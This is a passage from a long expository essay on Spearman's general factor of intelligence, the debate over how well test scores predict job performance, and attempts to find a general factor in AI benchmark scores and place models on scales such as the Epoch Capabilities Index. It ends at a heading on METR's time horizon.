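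If the tests draw different fractions of the elements, $p_1$ and $p_2$, they correlate at $\sqrt{p_1}\sqrt{p_2}$. This has the same form as Spearman's $a_1a_2$, so Thomson's model also predicts the falling numbers in the table and the nearly equal products. When the elements are numerous, nobody can use the correlations alone to tell the two models apart. Spearman's 1904 wording allowed for Thomson's model, since he wrote of a "fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and put off the question of its nature. He later became bolder and, according to Science News' *Essence of g*, thought that the general factor, which he called g, tapped into "mental energy".

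The statistician Cosma Shalizi revived Thomson's argument in his 2007 essay *g, a Statistical Myth*. He simulated tests that drew on many independent abilities, and a standard factor analysis still produced a strong general factor. He pointed out that whenever all the correlations are positive, the first component must give every test a positive weight, so finding a general factor adds nothing to the finding that the tests correlate. He also argued that psychologists help to produce the positive manifold themselves, because they doubt that a new test measures intelligence if it doesn't correlate with the old ones. That is a fair point about modern test batteries, but it applies less to Spearman's table, because nobody had chosen music and pitch discrimination for their correlation with Latin.

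### Abilities that help each other or share a bottleneck

Thomson's elements are rather abstract, and later researchers have proposed more specific mechanisms. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others grow, a theory they called *mutualism*. A child with a large vocabulary, for instance, learns more from books and gets more practice in reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of more new words. In a simplified version, each ability $x$ ends up at a limit of its own, $K$, plus a fraction $m$ of the other:

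$$x_1 = K_1 + m\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + m\,x_1$$

Let $m$ be a quarter. A child whose limits are both 15 will reach 20 in both vocabulary and reasoning. A second child with the same reasoning limit but a vocabulary limit of 30 will reach 36 in vocabulary and 24, rather than 20, in reasoning. If the two limits are uncorrelated across many children and have equal variance, the finished abilities still correlate at $2m/(1+m^2)$, or 0.47.

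Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed *process overlap theory* in 2016. They think that mental tests draw both on specific processes, such as handling words or shapes, and on processes that many different tests share, such as directing attention. A person must succeed at every process a problem requires, so a weak one acts as a bottleneck. Suppose a word puzzle needs language and attention, a shape puzzle needs spatial skill and attention, and someone has a 90% chance of getting the language or spatial part right but only a 50% chance of getting the attention part right. She solves 45% of both kinds. Perfect language would raise her score on word puzzles only to 50%, but if her chance on the attention part rose to 90%, she would solve 81% of both. Attention is itself a collection of processes, and no single one needs to be involved in every test. *What Is IQ?* therefore concludes that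 an IQ score is an index of specific abilities and does not reflect an underlying general one.

### What g's defenders reply

The psychologist Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of g after Spearman, argued that if g were only a by-product of arithmetic, it would change with the choice of tests. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues checked this with 436 adults who had taken three test batteries, and found that the general factors from the batteries correlated at 0.99 or more. Johnson repeated the study in 2008 with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, and nearly all of the correlations were at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, involved a battery of only four very similar reasoning tasks.

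This is good evidence that g is not peculiar to one set of tests, but Thomson's model also predicts it, because any two sufficiently broad samples from the same pool of elements will rank people in nearly the same way. If each test draws half of the elements at random, the total scores of two five-test batteries correlate at 0.83, and those of two twenty-test batteries at 0.95. Removing the parts peculiar to each test, as a factor model does, raises the correlation to 1.

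Linda Gottfredson, who wrote the definition of intelligence that fifty-two professors signed in the 1990s, instead looks for evidence outside the tests in *g Theory*. She reports that genetic influences on different abilities overlap in the same pattern as the test scores do, that differences in g become more heritable with age, and that virtually every difference in brain structure and function correlates with general ability to some extent. Jensen stressed that tests differ in how strongly they depend on g, so researchers can check whether the tests that depend on it most also best predict other things. Gottfredson finds that a higher g gives people a bigger advantage in tasks that require more complex processing.

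This evidence makes it hard to dismiss g as a statistical accident. Something biological evidently lies behind the scores, but it may not be a single thing. Gottfredson herself writes that no single gene variant has more than a minuscule influence, that the basis of g is dispersed throughout the brain, and that g is an emergent property of the brain working as a whole. Much of this description would also fit the elements in Thomson's model. His model also explains why complex tasks depend more on g, since they presumably draw on more elements. Geary (2025), in *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions*, thinks that g may be "just a summary variable" for differences at several levels, from brain networks to the connections between cells. If so, two people could have the same g but different strengths and weaknesses at those levels.

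### A cause or an index

Psychologists call a construct *reflective* if it causes the scores and *formative* if the scores make it up. The temperature of a room is like a reflective construct because it causes the readings of all the thermometers in the room. A price index is like a formative construct because it is an average of the prices of bread, fuel, rent and so on. The index rises when bread gets more expensive, but it doesn't cause bread to get more expensive. Borsboom and his co-authors require an attribute to cause the scores, so they could accept g as something that tests measure only if g is reflective.

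In principle, an intervention could distinguish the two. If a drug raised a single general ability, scores should rise on every test in proportion to how much each depends on that ability. If g is an index, teaching someone more words raises it a little, but only through the tests that use those words. Mutualism predicts that improving one ability will gradually improve others. Gottfredson finds no compelling evidence that any training, diet or drug has raised people's maximum level of g, and says that apparent gains from education and training programmes either don't spread to other tasks or fade away. On her reading, this counts against mutualism, at least outside the early years when abilities grow fastest. But it doesn't distinguish a single cause that nobody knows how to change from an index whose parts have to be improved one by one.

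A forecaster can use the general factor without first settling what it measures, just as someone can use olympiad scores to predict algebra scores without knowing what the olympiad scores measure.

### How 0.28 became 0.51

For two decades, psychologists usually quoted a correlation of 0.51 between intelligence test scores and job performance, taken from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The correlation that researchers observed was much lower. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces how the observed figure became 0.51.

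The data came from the United States Employment Service, which gave its General Aptitude Test Battery to workers in hundreds of studies and mostly asked supervisors to rate their performance. In jobs of medium complexity, test scores correlated 0.28 with the ratings. The first of Hunter's two corrections was for disagreement between supervisors about the same worker. He took the correlation between two supervisors' ratings to be 0.60 and divided 0.28 by $\sqrt{0.60}$, much as Spearman did with the target, to get 0.36. This estimates how well the test would predict ratings free of this source of error.

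His other correction was for *range restriction*. An employer wants to know how well a test predicts performance among applicants, but researchers can only rate the people who got the job. If the firm hired by test score, these people all have fairly high scores, and with less variation in scores the correlation shrinks. If $U$ is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees, the usual correction is

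$$r_{\text{applicants}} = \frac{U\,r}{\sqrt{1+r^2(U^2-1)}}$$

Hunter estimated that $U$ was about 1.5. With $r = 0.36$, the formula gives about 0.50, close to his final figure of 0.51.

Sackett and colleagues object that the employers in these studies had not used the test to hire anyone. They had chosen people by some other method, perhaps an interview, which narrows the range of test scores only as far as the two are related. Say that a firm hires the better half of its applicants by interview. The spread of interview scores falls to 0.60 of what it was. But if interview and test scores correlate at 0.5, which is about the highest correlation between different selection methods that Sackett and colleagues could find, the spread of test scores falls only to

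$$\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2\,(1-0.6^2)} \approx 0.92$$

and $U$ is about 1.09. To get 1.5, the firm's method would have to correlate at least 0.8 with the test, even if it hired very few applicants. Sackett and colleagues therefore kept the correction for supervisors' errors but dropped the one for range restriction. They combined the American studies with two European reviews and arrived at 0.31.

### The dispute over the correction

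Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that Hunter based his correction on data rather than a guess. He compared the spread of scores in each sample, which the test manual reports, with the spread in the whole working population. They argue that if employees' scores vary less than the population's, the correction is necessary whatever the cause, including people leaving jobs that don't suit them or being promoted. They recommend separate corrected correlations for different types of job, from 0.39 for unskilled work to 0.74 for professional and managerial work. The observed correlations were 0.13 and 0.32, so the corrections more than double both.

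*A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues, reports that Hunter's method, applied to a newer set of the same studies with about 38,000 workers, suggests that scores vary only 6% more among applicants than among employees. Other researchers went back to hundreds of the original technical reports and also found less restriction than Hunter had. Adjusted for the fact that applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce, their result corresponds to a $U$ of about 1.16, which would raise Hunter's 0.36 to about 0.41. Sackett and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, since the 0.51 depends on a degree of restriction that two sets of data fail to reproduce. But making no correction, as they do, probably underestimates the true figure slightly, which they acknowledge.

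Their critics still argued for using the tests in hiring and admissions. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) did so in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, and Ones and Viswesvaran were among the co-authors.

### Supervisors' opinions and hands-on tests

So far, "job performance" has meant supervisors' ratings. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, think this explains much of the disagreement. In data that Hunter published separately in 1983, general ability correlated 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but 0.49 with hands-on work tests, after correction for errors in measuring performance but not for range restriction. In a large United States Army project, its corrected correlation was 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers and 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. Scores on reasoning tests even correlated 0.27 with how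 well law enforcement recruits could hit a stationary target with a handgun.

The Army's measure of soldiering included written tests of job knowledge, so part of the 0.65 may come from the shared method that Campbell and Fiske warned about. The hands-on results are harder to explain this way. Sackett and colleagues agree that their conclusions apply only to supervisors' ratings, and that ability is likely to be an important predictor of learning and of the technical side of a job.

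Cucina and Hayes also find it paradoxical that the estimates keep falling while jobs become more complex, since ability matters more in complex jobs. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports a correlation with overall performance of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. Commenting on an earlier version, Ones and Viswesvaran worried that recent studies tend to come from people promoting new kinds of test, who have an interest in making the old ones look weak. Sackett and colleagues checked and found no such difference between those studies and others.

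Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, offer a possible solution. They analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that the share of variation in performance explained by ability had fallen from as much as 42.3% to 2.6% (correlations of 0.65 and 0.16). They attribute the fall to more jobs requiring a degree, which has made the applicants for any one job more alike in ability. Ability could then matter as much as ever for doing the work, but the test would be less useful to an employer choosing among these applicants.

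Each competing figure for the correlation $r$ implies a chance that, of two workers chosen at random, the one with the higher test score is also the better performer. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, that chance is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$.

| Estimate for job performance | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|
| No relation | 0 | 50% |
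| *A Contemporary Look*, corrected | 0.22 | 57% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 60% |
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 67% |

Even if Schmidt and Hunter are right about how well test scores predict job performance, an employer who uses the scores to choose between two people will often choose the wrong one. But the tests can still benefit an employer who hires thousands of people a good deal, even if the lowest estimate is correct.

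### Education and income

In 2007, Tarmo Strenze combined studies that followed people for decades to see whether test scores in youth predict later outcomes. Intelligence correlated about 0.56 with how much education people got, 0.43 with the status of their occupation and 0.20 with their income. By the same calculation as above, the higher scorer of two people has a 69% chance of getting more education but only a 56% chance of earning more.

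Strenze also found that intelligence was not an overwhelmingly better predictor of these outcomes than school grades or the position of a person's parents. These three predictors overlap, so one can't add their predictions together. Some of the connection between intelligence and education exists because many schools and universities select students by tests and examinations that resemble intelligence tests. Gottfredson thinks that g affects people's lives, but warns that prediction alone doesn't prove it. Parents' wealth, for instance, could improve both a child's test score and her later income.

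### What specific abilities add

If general ability predicts an outcome, an employer may ask whether it is worth also testing more specific abilities, such as spatial skill. *Incremental validity* is how much a score improves a prediction already made from other information. Malcolm Ree, James Earles and Mark Teachout examined it for Air Force recruits in seven jobs in *Predicting Job Performance: Not Much More Than g* (1994). They used the first principal component of the recruits' entrance tests as the measure of general ability, or g, and the remaining components as measures of specific abilities and knowledge. General ability was the best predictor of every measure of job performance, and the specific components added a statistically significant but small amount.

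Part of the reason is arithmetical. Let g correlate $r_g$ with performance and a specific test $r_s$, and let the two correlate $c$ with each other. The best combination of the two then has a correlation of

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{r_g^2 + r_s^2 - 2\,r_g r_s c}{1-c^2}}$$

Suppose that g correlates with performance at 0.50 and a spatial test correlates with it at 0.40. If g and the spatial test correlate with each other at 0.7, using both raises the correlation with performance only from 0.50 to 0.505, because the spatial test mostly duplicates the information in g. If they correlate at 0.3, using both raises it to 0.56. The specific abilities that researchers have tested most often are the ones that correlate most strongly with g, so finding that they add little is weaker evidence about other abilities.

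How well g predicts also depends on the outcome. Gottfredson maintains that g accounts for most of the predictive power of broad test batteries, but that spatial ability adds to it in the visual arts and the hard sciences. She also makes an exception for groups with a narrow range of g, such as students at elite colleges. Their general ability is too similar to explain much of the difference in their outcomes. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), written for the centenary of Spearman's article, likewise holds that specific abilities refine long-term forecasts. A careers adviser may well find a profile of strengths more useful than the total, because two pupils with equal totals may be suited to different careers, such as engineering and law.

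### Forecasting without a cause

A pupil's general score alone is enough to forecast that she will probably do better than a lower scorer on a mental test that neither has taken, stay longer in education and learn a job more easily. The forecast works equally well whether the score reflects one ability, a sample of Thomson's elements or abilities that helped each other grow. It requires only that the pupil resemble the people in the earlier studies and that the correlations found there still hold. The falling figures for how well scores predict job performance suggest that those correlations may not hold for long.

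A school that wants to improve a pupil's prospects needs to know more than how test scores correlate with later outcomes. If it drills her in vocabulary until her total score rises by ten points, the correlations seem to predict a better job, but they were measured in people who had not been drilled. If g is an index, she has gained some words and whatever benefits those words bring. If g is a single ability that the drill did not change, the test now overestimates her ability, and any forecast based on her new score will be too high.

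## Whether AI systems have a general factor

Spearman's method also works with language models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls this analogy mathematical rather than cognitive. Scores in law and physics can correlate across models as they do across pupils, even if models don't solve physics problems the way pupils do.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. Every benchmark might measure a separate, unrelated ability, so that a model's mathematics score would not help predict how well it follows instructions. People who read leaderboards one column at a time implicitly assume this. At the other extreme, a single general ability might account for everything the benchmarks have in common. Between the extremes, there might be a few broad abilities that overlap.

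Factor analysis detects only the abilities on which models differ. If every model in a sample writes flawless English, their English scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks. The ADeLe Team, who favour a different method, argued in 2026 that this makes the results for AI unstable. Human abilities have much the same structure from one decade to the next, but developers replace the population of models every few months.

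### One factor, two or three

Ryan Burnell and colleagues made the first attempt to answer this question in 2023. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, they analysed 29 language models' results on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They needed three factors to explain the results, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as they had expected with so few language models.

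Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data. They analysed 591 models, which remained after they removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They also expected four narrower abilities, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

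The correlations were high partly because some of the tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, so luck hardly affected the scores. Among the six tests with at most 52 questions, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also rather alike, since none covered spatial ability, memory or speed. Gignac had argued earlier that AI systems show achievement more than intelligence, but he and Ilić left the question open here. Their correlations can't settle it, because a model that had memorised more of everything would also do better on all the tests.

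Other researchers wanted to use such factors for forecasting. A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues took 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks and found that the first principal component had about 80% of the variance and the first three had 97%. They then predicted a model's score on a further task from its position on these three components:

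$$\text{score} \approx \sigma(\beta_1 s_1 + \beta_2 s_2 + \beta_3 s_3 + \alpha)$$

Here $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the model's positions, the other letters are constants for the task, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. They fitted the constants to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger models would do. These *observational scaling laws* were more accurate than laws based on size or computing power alone.

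Later studies also disagree about the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two components, a general capability and one he called "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement to changing models and narrow selections of benchmarks (Burnham's were mostly mathematics and reasoning). But the disagreement is partly a matter of convention. If a first component explains 80% of the variance and a second explains 10%, one analyst may report one factor and another two.

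### A first component that rose and fell

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) studied how the correlations between benchmark scores changed over time. It used scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because the newest benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out and developers stop reporting scores on the old ones. On the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82.

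Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance and the second for 7%. He then dropped GPQA Diamond, which left 22 models with complete scores, and analysed four periods separately.

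| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in the second period all the laboratories took the same approach, training larger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Then they began to specialise. From September 2024 they also released reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. These models excelled at hard mathematics and science.

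The 64% comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a significance test. It is also roughly what chance would produce. Four models' scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance, and it would account for about 60% on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. The last row of the table is therefore compatible with anything from no general factor to a fairly strong one.

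The fall between the second and third periods has better support. With five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%, and both figures are well above chance. But specialisation isn't the only possible reason. Suppose that general ability accounts for 90% of the variance in each benchmark and everything else for 10%. If the next generation of models varies only half as much in ability, the variance due to ability falls to a quarter, from 0.9 to 0.225. The correlations then fall from 0.9 to

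$$\frac{0.225}{0.225+0.1} \approx 0.69$$

and the first component's share of five benchmarks falls from 92% to 75%, although no model has specialised. This is the same range restriction that complicates studies of hiring. It may well have happened here, because the models' average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and scores have less room to vary as they approach 100%.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he took as evidence that models improve in one area at the expense of another. But removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in it, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score, and a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. Five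 interchangeable benchmarks with no trade-offs would have correlations of −0.25 after this step. The positive correlations are more informative. MATH still correlated 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K correlated 0.53 with HumanEval, which suggests one cluster for hard reasoning and another for routine procedures.

He attaches most importance to the first component's turn of 6.4 degrees when he added the model DeepSeek V3. This turn is small (its cosine is 0.994), so the benchmarks' weights barely changed. He also found that removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set turns the component by 5.6 degrees, so most of the effect may come from this one unusual model.

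### Better because newer

Most benchmark scores rise from year to year, and this alone can make them correlate. Suppose one team improves a company's models at chess every year and another improves them at translation, using unrelated methods. If the shared upward trend accounts for 90% of the variance in each benchmark, each correlates with release date at $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95, and the two correlate with each other at $\sqrt{0.9}\times\sqrt{0.9} = 0.9$. The first principal component of five such benchmarks would account for 92% of their variance, even if the models had no general ability.

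In Krakauer's data the trend was weaker than this but still strong. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores, which by itself would produce a correlation of 0.58 between them. After he subtracted the trend from all five benchmarks, the ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So a model that scores higher on one benchmark than its release date predicts tends to do the same on the others.

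Both the unadjusted figure of 90% and the adjusted figure of 77% are valid. If children aged 5 to 15 all take the same tests, their scores will correlate strongly, mostly because the older ones do better at everything. Adjusting for age shows whether some children are ahead of others of the same age, but a fifteen-year-old can still do more than a five-year-old. Likewise, someone choosing between an old model and a new one has no reason to ignore the new one's advantage. The adjusted figure matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether the abilities have a common cause.

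*One Capability or Many?* (2026) makes the same adjustment for release date and, for some models, also adjusts for training compute. After adjusting for date, it finds factors that still correlate strongly with one another. This result is closer to several overlapping abilities than to either extreme in *AI Cartography*.

### Size, shared data and family resemblance

Larger models, meaning those with more *parameters* (the internal numbers that training adjusts), also tend to do better on most tests. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated 0.54 with the general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about ten billion parameters and more slowly after that. In Burnell's smaller sample, the logarithm of size correlated 0.70 with the comprehension factor. A general factor might therefore reflect little more than which developers could afford to train large models.

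Training data can have a similar effect. Krakauer notes that most developers train on overlapping collections of text from the internet. A larger or cleaner collection probably contains more good material on law, physics and programming, so differences in how much of this material models were trained on could raise or lower many scores together. Text that all models were trained on equally can't explain why some do better than others. The scores would correlate because each test draws on some of the same material, much as in Thomson's model.

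A study's effective sample can also be much smaller than the number of models it tests. If 500 models are all variants of ten originals, they amount to little more than ten independent cases. Chance correlations between two unrelated benchmarks rarely exceed ±0.09 across 500 independent models, but can easily reach about ±0.63 across ten. Ilić and Gignac checked for this problem by repeating their analysis on samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, and the results were very similar. However, they selected the 591 mainly by how much the models' names and sizes differed, so some probably still share an ancestor. Krakauer's 39 models came from only seven organisations, with 11 from Anthropic and 10 from OpenAI. "Claudiness" suggests that family resemblance can be strong enough to form its own component.

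Developers also know which benchmarks the public will look at. If a laboratory tunes its next model for the same five famous tests, all five scores will rise together and correlate with those of other laboratories' models tuned the same way. Pupils, by contrast, don't usually choose their own examinations and rarely get to practise on the paper in advance. A general factor produced by tuning would fail to predict performance on tests that the developers hadn't prepared for.

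### Separating size from ability

Kearns tried to control for model size in a thesis that uses 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The models were tested on 19 sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.64, and removing the effect of size lowered it to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation between abilities, but far from all of it.

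An ordinary factor analysis of these scores produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, has two steps. In simplified form,

$$\text{ability} = w\,\log(\text{size}) + \text{deviation}$$

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{loading} \times \text{ability} + \text{error}$$

where $w$ is the effect of size on that ability, and the deviation allows two models of the same size to differ. The loading is how strongly a set of questions depends on the ability, and quirks such as odd wording go into the error instead of distorting the ability. The full version has five abilities, and it adjusts the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped way in which they usually rise with size. Three of the five were substantial, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first mainly concerns counting and simple formulas,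 the second concerns sarcasm and common sense, and the third, which appears mostly in the largest models, concerns keeping track of things over many steps.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion, a stand-in for size, but a result in the thesis counts against this. When Kearns adjusted the scores for the S-shape but left size out of the model, nearly the same three factors appeared, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The adjustment, rather than the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor. Size also accounted for only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Even if it accounted for all of it, that would not make the ability unreal, just as height is real even though nutrition helps to explain it.

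### Predicting tasks the analysis has not seen

Kearns also tested how well the estimated abilities predict new tasks, by leaving out each of the 19 sets of questions in turn and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted set to estimate how they related to these abilities, and predicted the highest 20% from that relationship. The average squared error, on the adjusted scale, was 1.156 for the structured capabilities model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone.

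Size alone did much worse than the other two methods, which is further evidence that benchmark scores contain information about ability that size does not. The gap between the two better methods may be due to chance ($p = 0.637$). The structured capabilities model did better on 12 of the 19 sets, and 19 flips of a fair coin would give at least 12 heads 18% of the time. About 70% of its average advantage came from a single set, which asks when someone could have been at a given place. All the questions were multiple-choice and from the same benchmark, so this is a fairly easy test of generality. Both methods used five dimensions, so we can't tell from this comparison how well a single factor would have done.

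*One Capability or Many?* uses both factor analysis and predictions of omitted benchmarks. According to its subtitle, the two methods give conflicting results for economic benchmarks. A benchmark may fit a factor well and still be hard to predict, or fit poorly and be easy to predict, so one kind of evidence can't replace the other.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales in advance instead of extracting factors from a population. Each scale has a rubric for rating how much a question demands. Eleven scales concern abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five concern fields of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, giving ratings from 0 to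 "5 or above", and the researchers checked its ratings against those of people.

The researchers then measure how often a model succeeds at each level of demand, and summarise the results as an *ability profile*. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales. It would probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its level on the second scale is 2, below the 4 required. A model with the same average but a 4 on the second scale would probably succeed. Unlike a factor score, a model's profile doesn't change when other models are added to the sample.

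For each of 15 models, they also trained a program to predict from the ratings which questions the model would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by how often a question the model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The ADeLe Team, which includes Zhou, reports scores from 0.78 to 0.88 for new questions from familiar tasks, and from 0.73 to 0.85 for tasks the program had not seen. The average fell only from about 0.82 to 0.80, so the predictions were nearly as accurate on new tasks.

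Zhou and colleagues' result is impressive, but it doesn't show that 18 abilities predict better than one. Their method did better than programs that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially on new tasks, but the comparison in their summary doesn't include predictions from one general ability. A general factor helps to predict which of two models will do better, whereas their program predicts which questions a particular model will get right. A model's general ability is the same for every question, so it can't by itself distinguish the questions the model will pass from those it will fail. A fair comparison would also need a rating of each question's overall difficulty, to test how much the 18 separate ratings add. Some of the gain may not come from abilities at all, since Zhou and colleagues attribute an important part of the predictability to how unusual, long or guessable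 a question is.

The models' profiles do provide a different kind of evidence for several distinct abilities. Larger models mostly gained in knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step gained in quantitative and logical reasoning, learning, and understanding other people. If developers can raise some abilities much more than others by changing how they build a model, then a single cause can't account for all the differences between models. The 15 models included GPT-4o and o1 but none released after early 2025, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more capable models have appeared since.

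The team also considers it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their performance is jagged, with odd gaps between strengths and weaknesses. But even a dominant factor leaves room for gaps. Say that scores on a typical benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, as they did on average in Ilić and Gignac's sample, and that a general factor accounts for 90% of the variance. Two models with exactly the same general ability will still typically differ on any one benchmark by about

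$$20 \times \sqrt{0.1 + 0.1} \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

If the factor accounts for 66%, the typical difference is about 16 points. A general factor is therefore most useful for comparing models that are far apart, such as a flagship model and one from three years earlier. It is much less useful to an engineer choosing between Astra and Fable 5.1 for writing software, because their general scores were almost equal.

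## Placing AI systems on a single capability scale

Epoch AI calculated those almost equal scores from dozens of benchmarks, although most models have been tested on only a fraction of them. Comparing two models that have no benchmark in common requires a formula that separates a model's ability from a benchmark's difficulty.

Psychologists already had one for examination questions, which they call items. An *item response model* gives the chance that a test-taker succeeds on an item:

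$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The slope $a$ is how sharply the chance changes as ability rises past the difficulty. With a slope of 1, the chance of success is 27% for a test-taker one unit below the difficulty, 73% for a test-taker one unit above it, and 88% for a test-taker two units above it. With a slope of 2, the chance is 88% at one unit above.

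Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark, a new model has taken only a hard one, and both scored 50%. A third model took both and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are three units apart. The old and new models are also three units apart, because a score of 50% puts each model's capability level with its benchmark's difficulty. The formula predicts that the new model would score 95% on the easy benchmark and the old model 5% on the hard one. Running the models on those benchmarks would test these predictions.

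The comparison depends on accurate scores from the third model, which connects the benchmarks. If that model had seen some of the easy questions in training and would otherwise have scored only 73%, the real distance is two units instead of three. Benchmarks also differ in slope, which can't be estimated from one shared model, so a reliable scale needs many models that have each been tested on several benchmarks.

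### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to whole benchmarks, using a model's average score as $P$. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then adjusted the abilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

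The benchmark scores alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public version of the scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI scales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, gets 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with a score of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with 130, just as a day at 23°C is not 15% hotter than one at 20°C.

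A score on the index is easier to interpret alongside the benchmark results it corresponds to. Epoch AI, for example, lists GPT-5 mini at 142, with 78% on a mock mathematics competition for school pupils and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year on their scale since 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.7 to 0.8 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the index, so the improvement is roughly 15 index points a year. Epoch AI's figure of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 is 24 points above that of GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. That is about 19 points a year, but it compares only two models, and a trend that ends at a new record tends to look steep.

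The index assumes that one number can describe a model, which the previous section's evidence suggests is a fair approximation for models that are far apart in ability. Ho and colleagues checked how well the models' estimated abilities reproduce their benchmark scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average. The predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a software benchmark and too high for several Claude models on a benchmark that tests identifying where a photograph was taken.

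The choice of benchmarks still affects the result. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty makes it count twice without adding any information about the models. Ho and colleagues estimated abilities separately from benchmarks that developers publicise and from ones they don't. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

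### METR's time horizon

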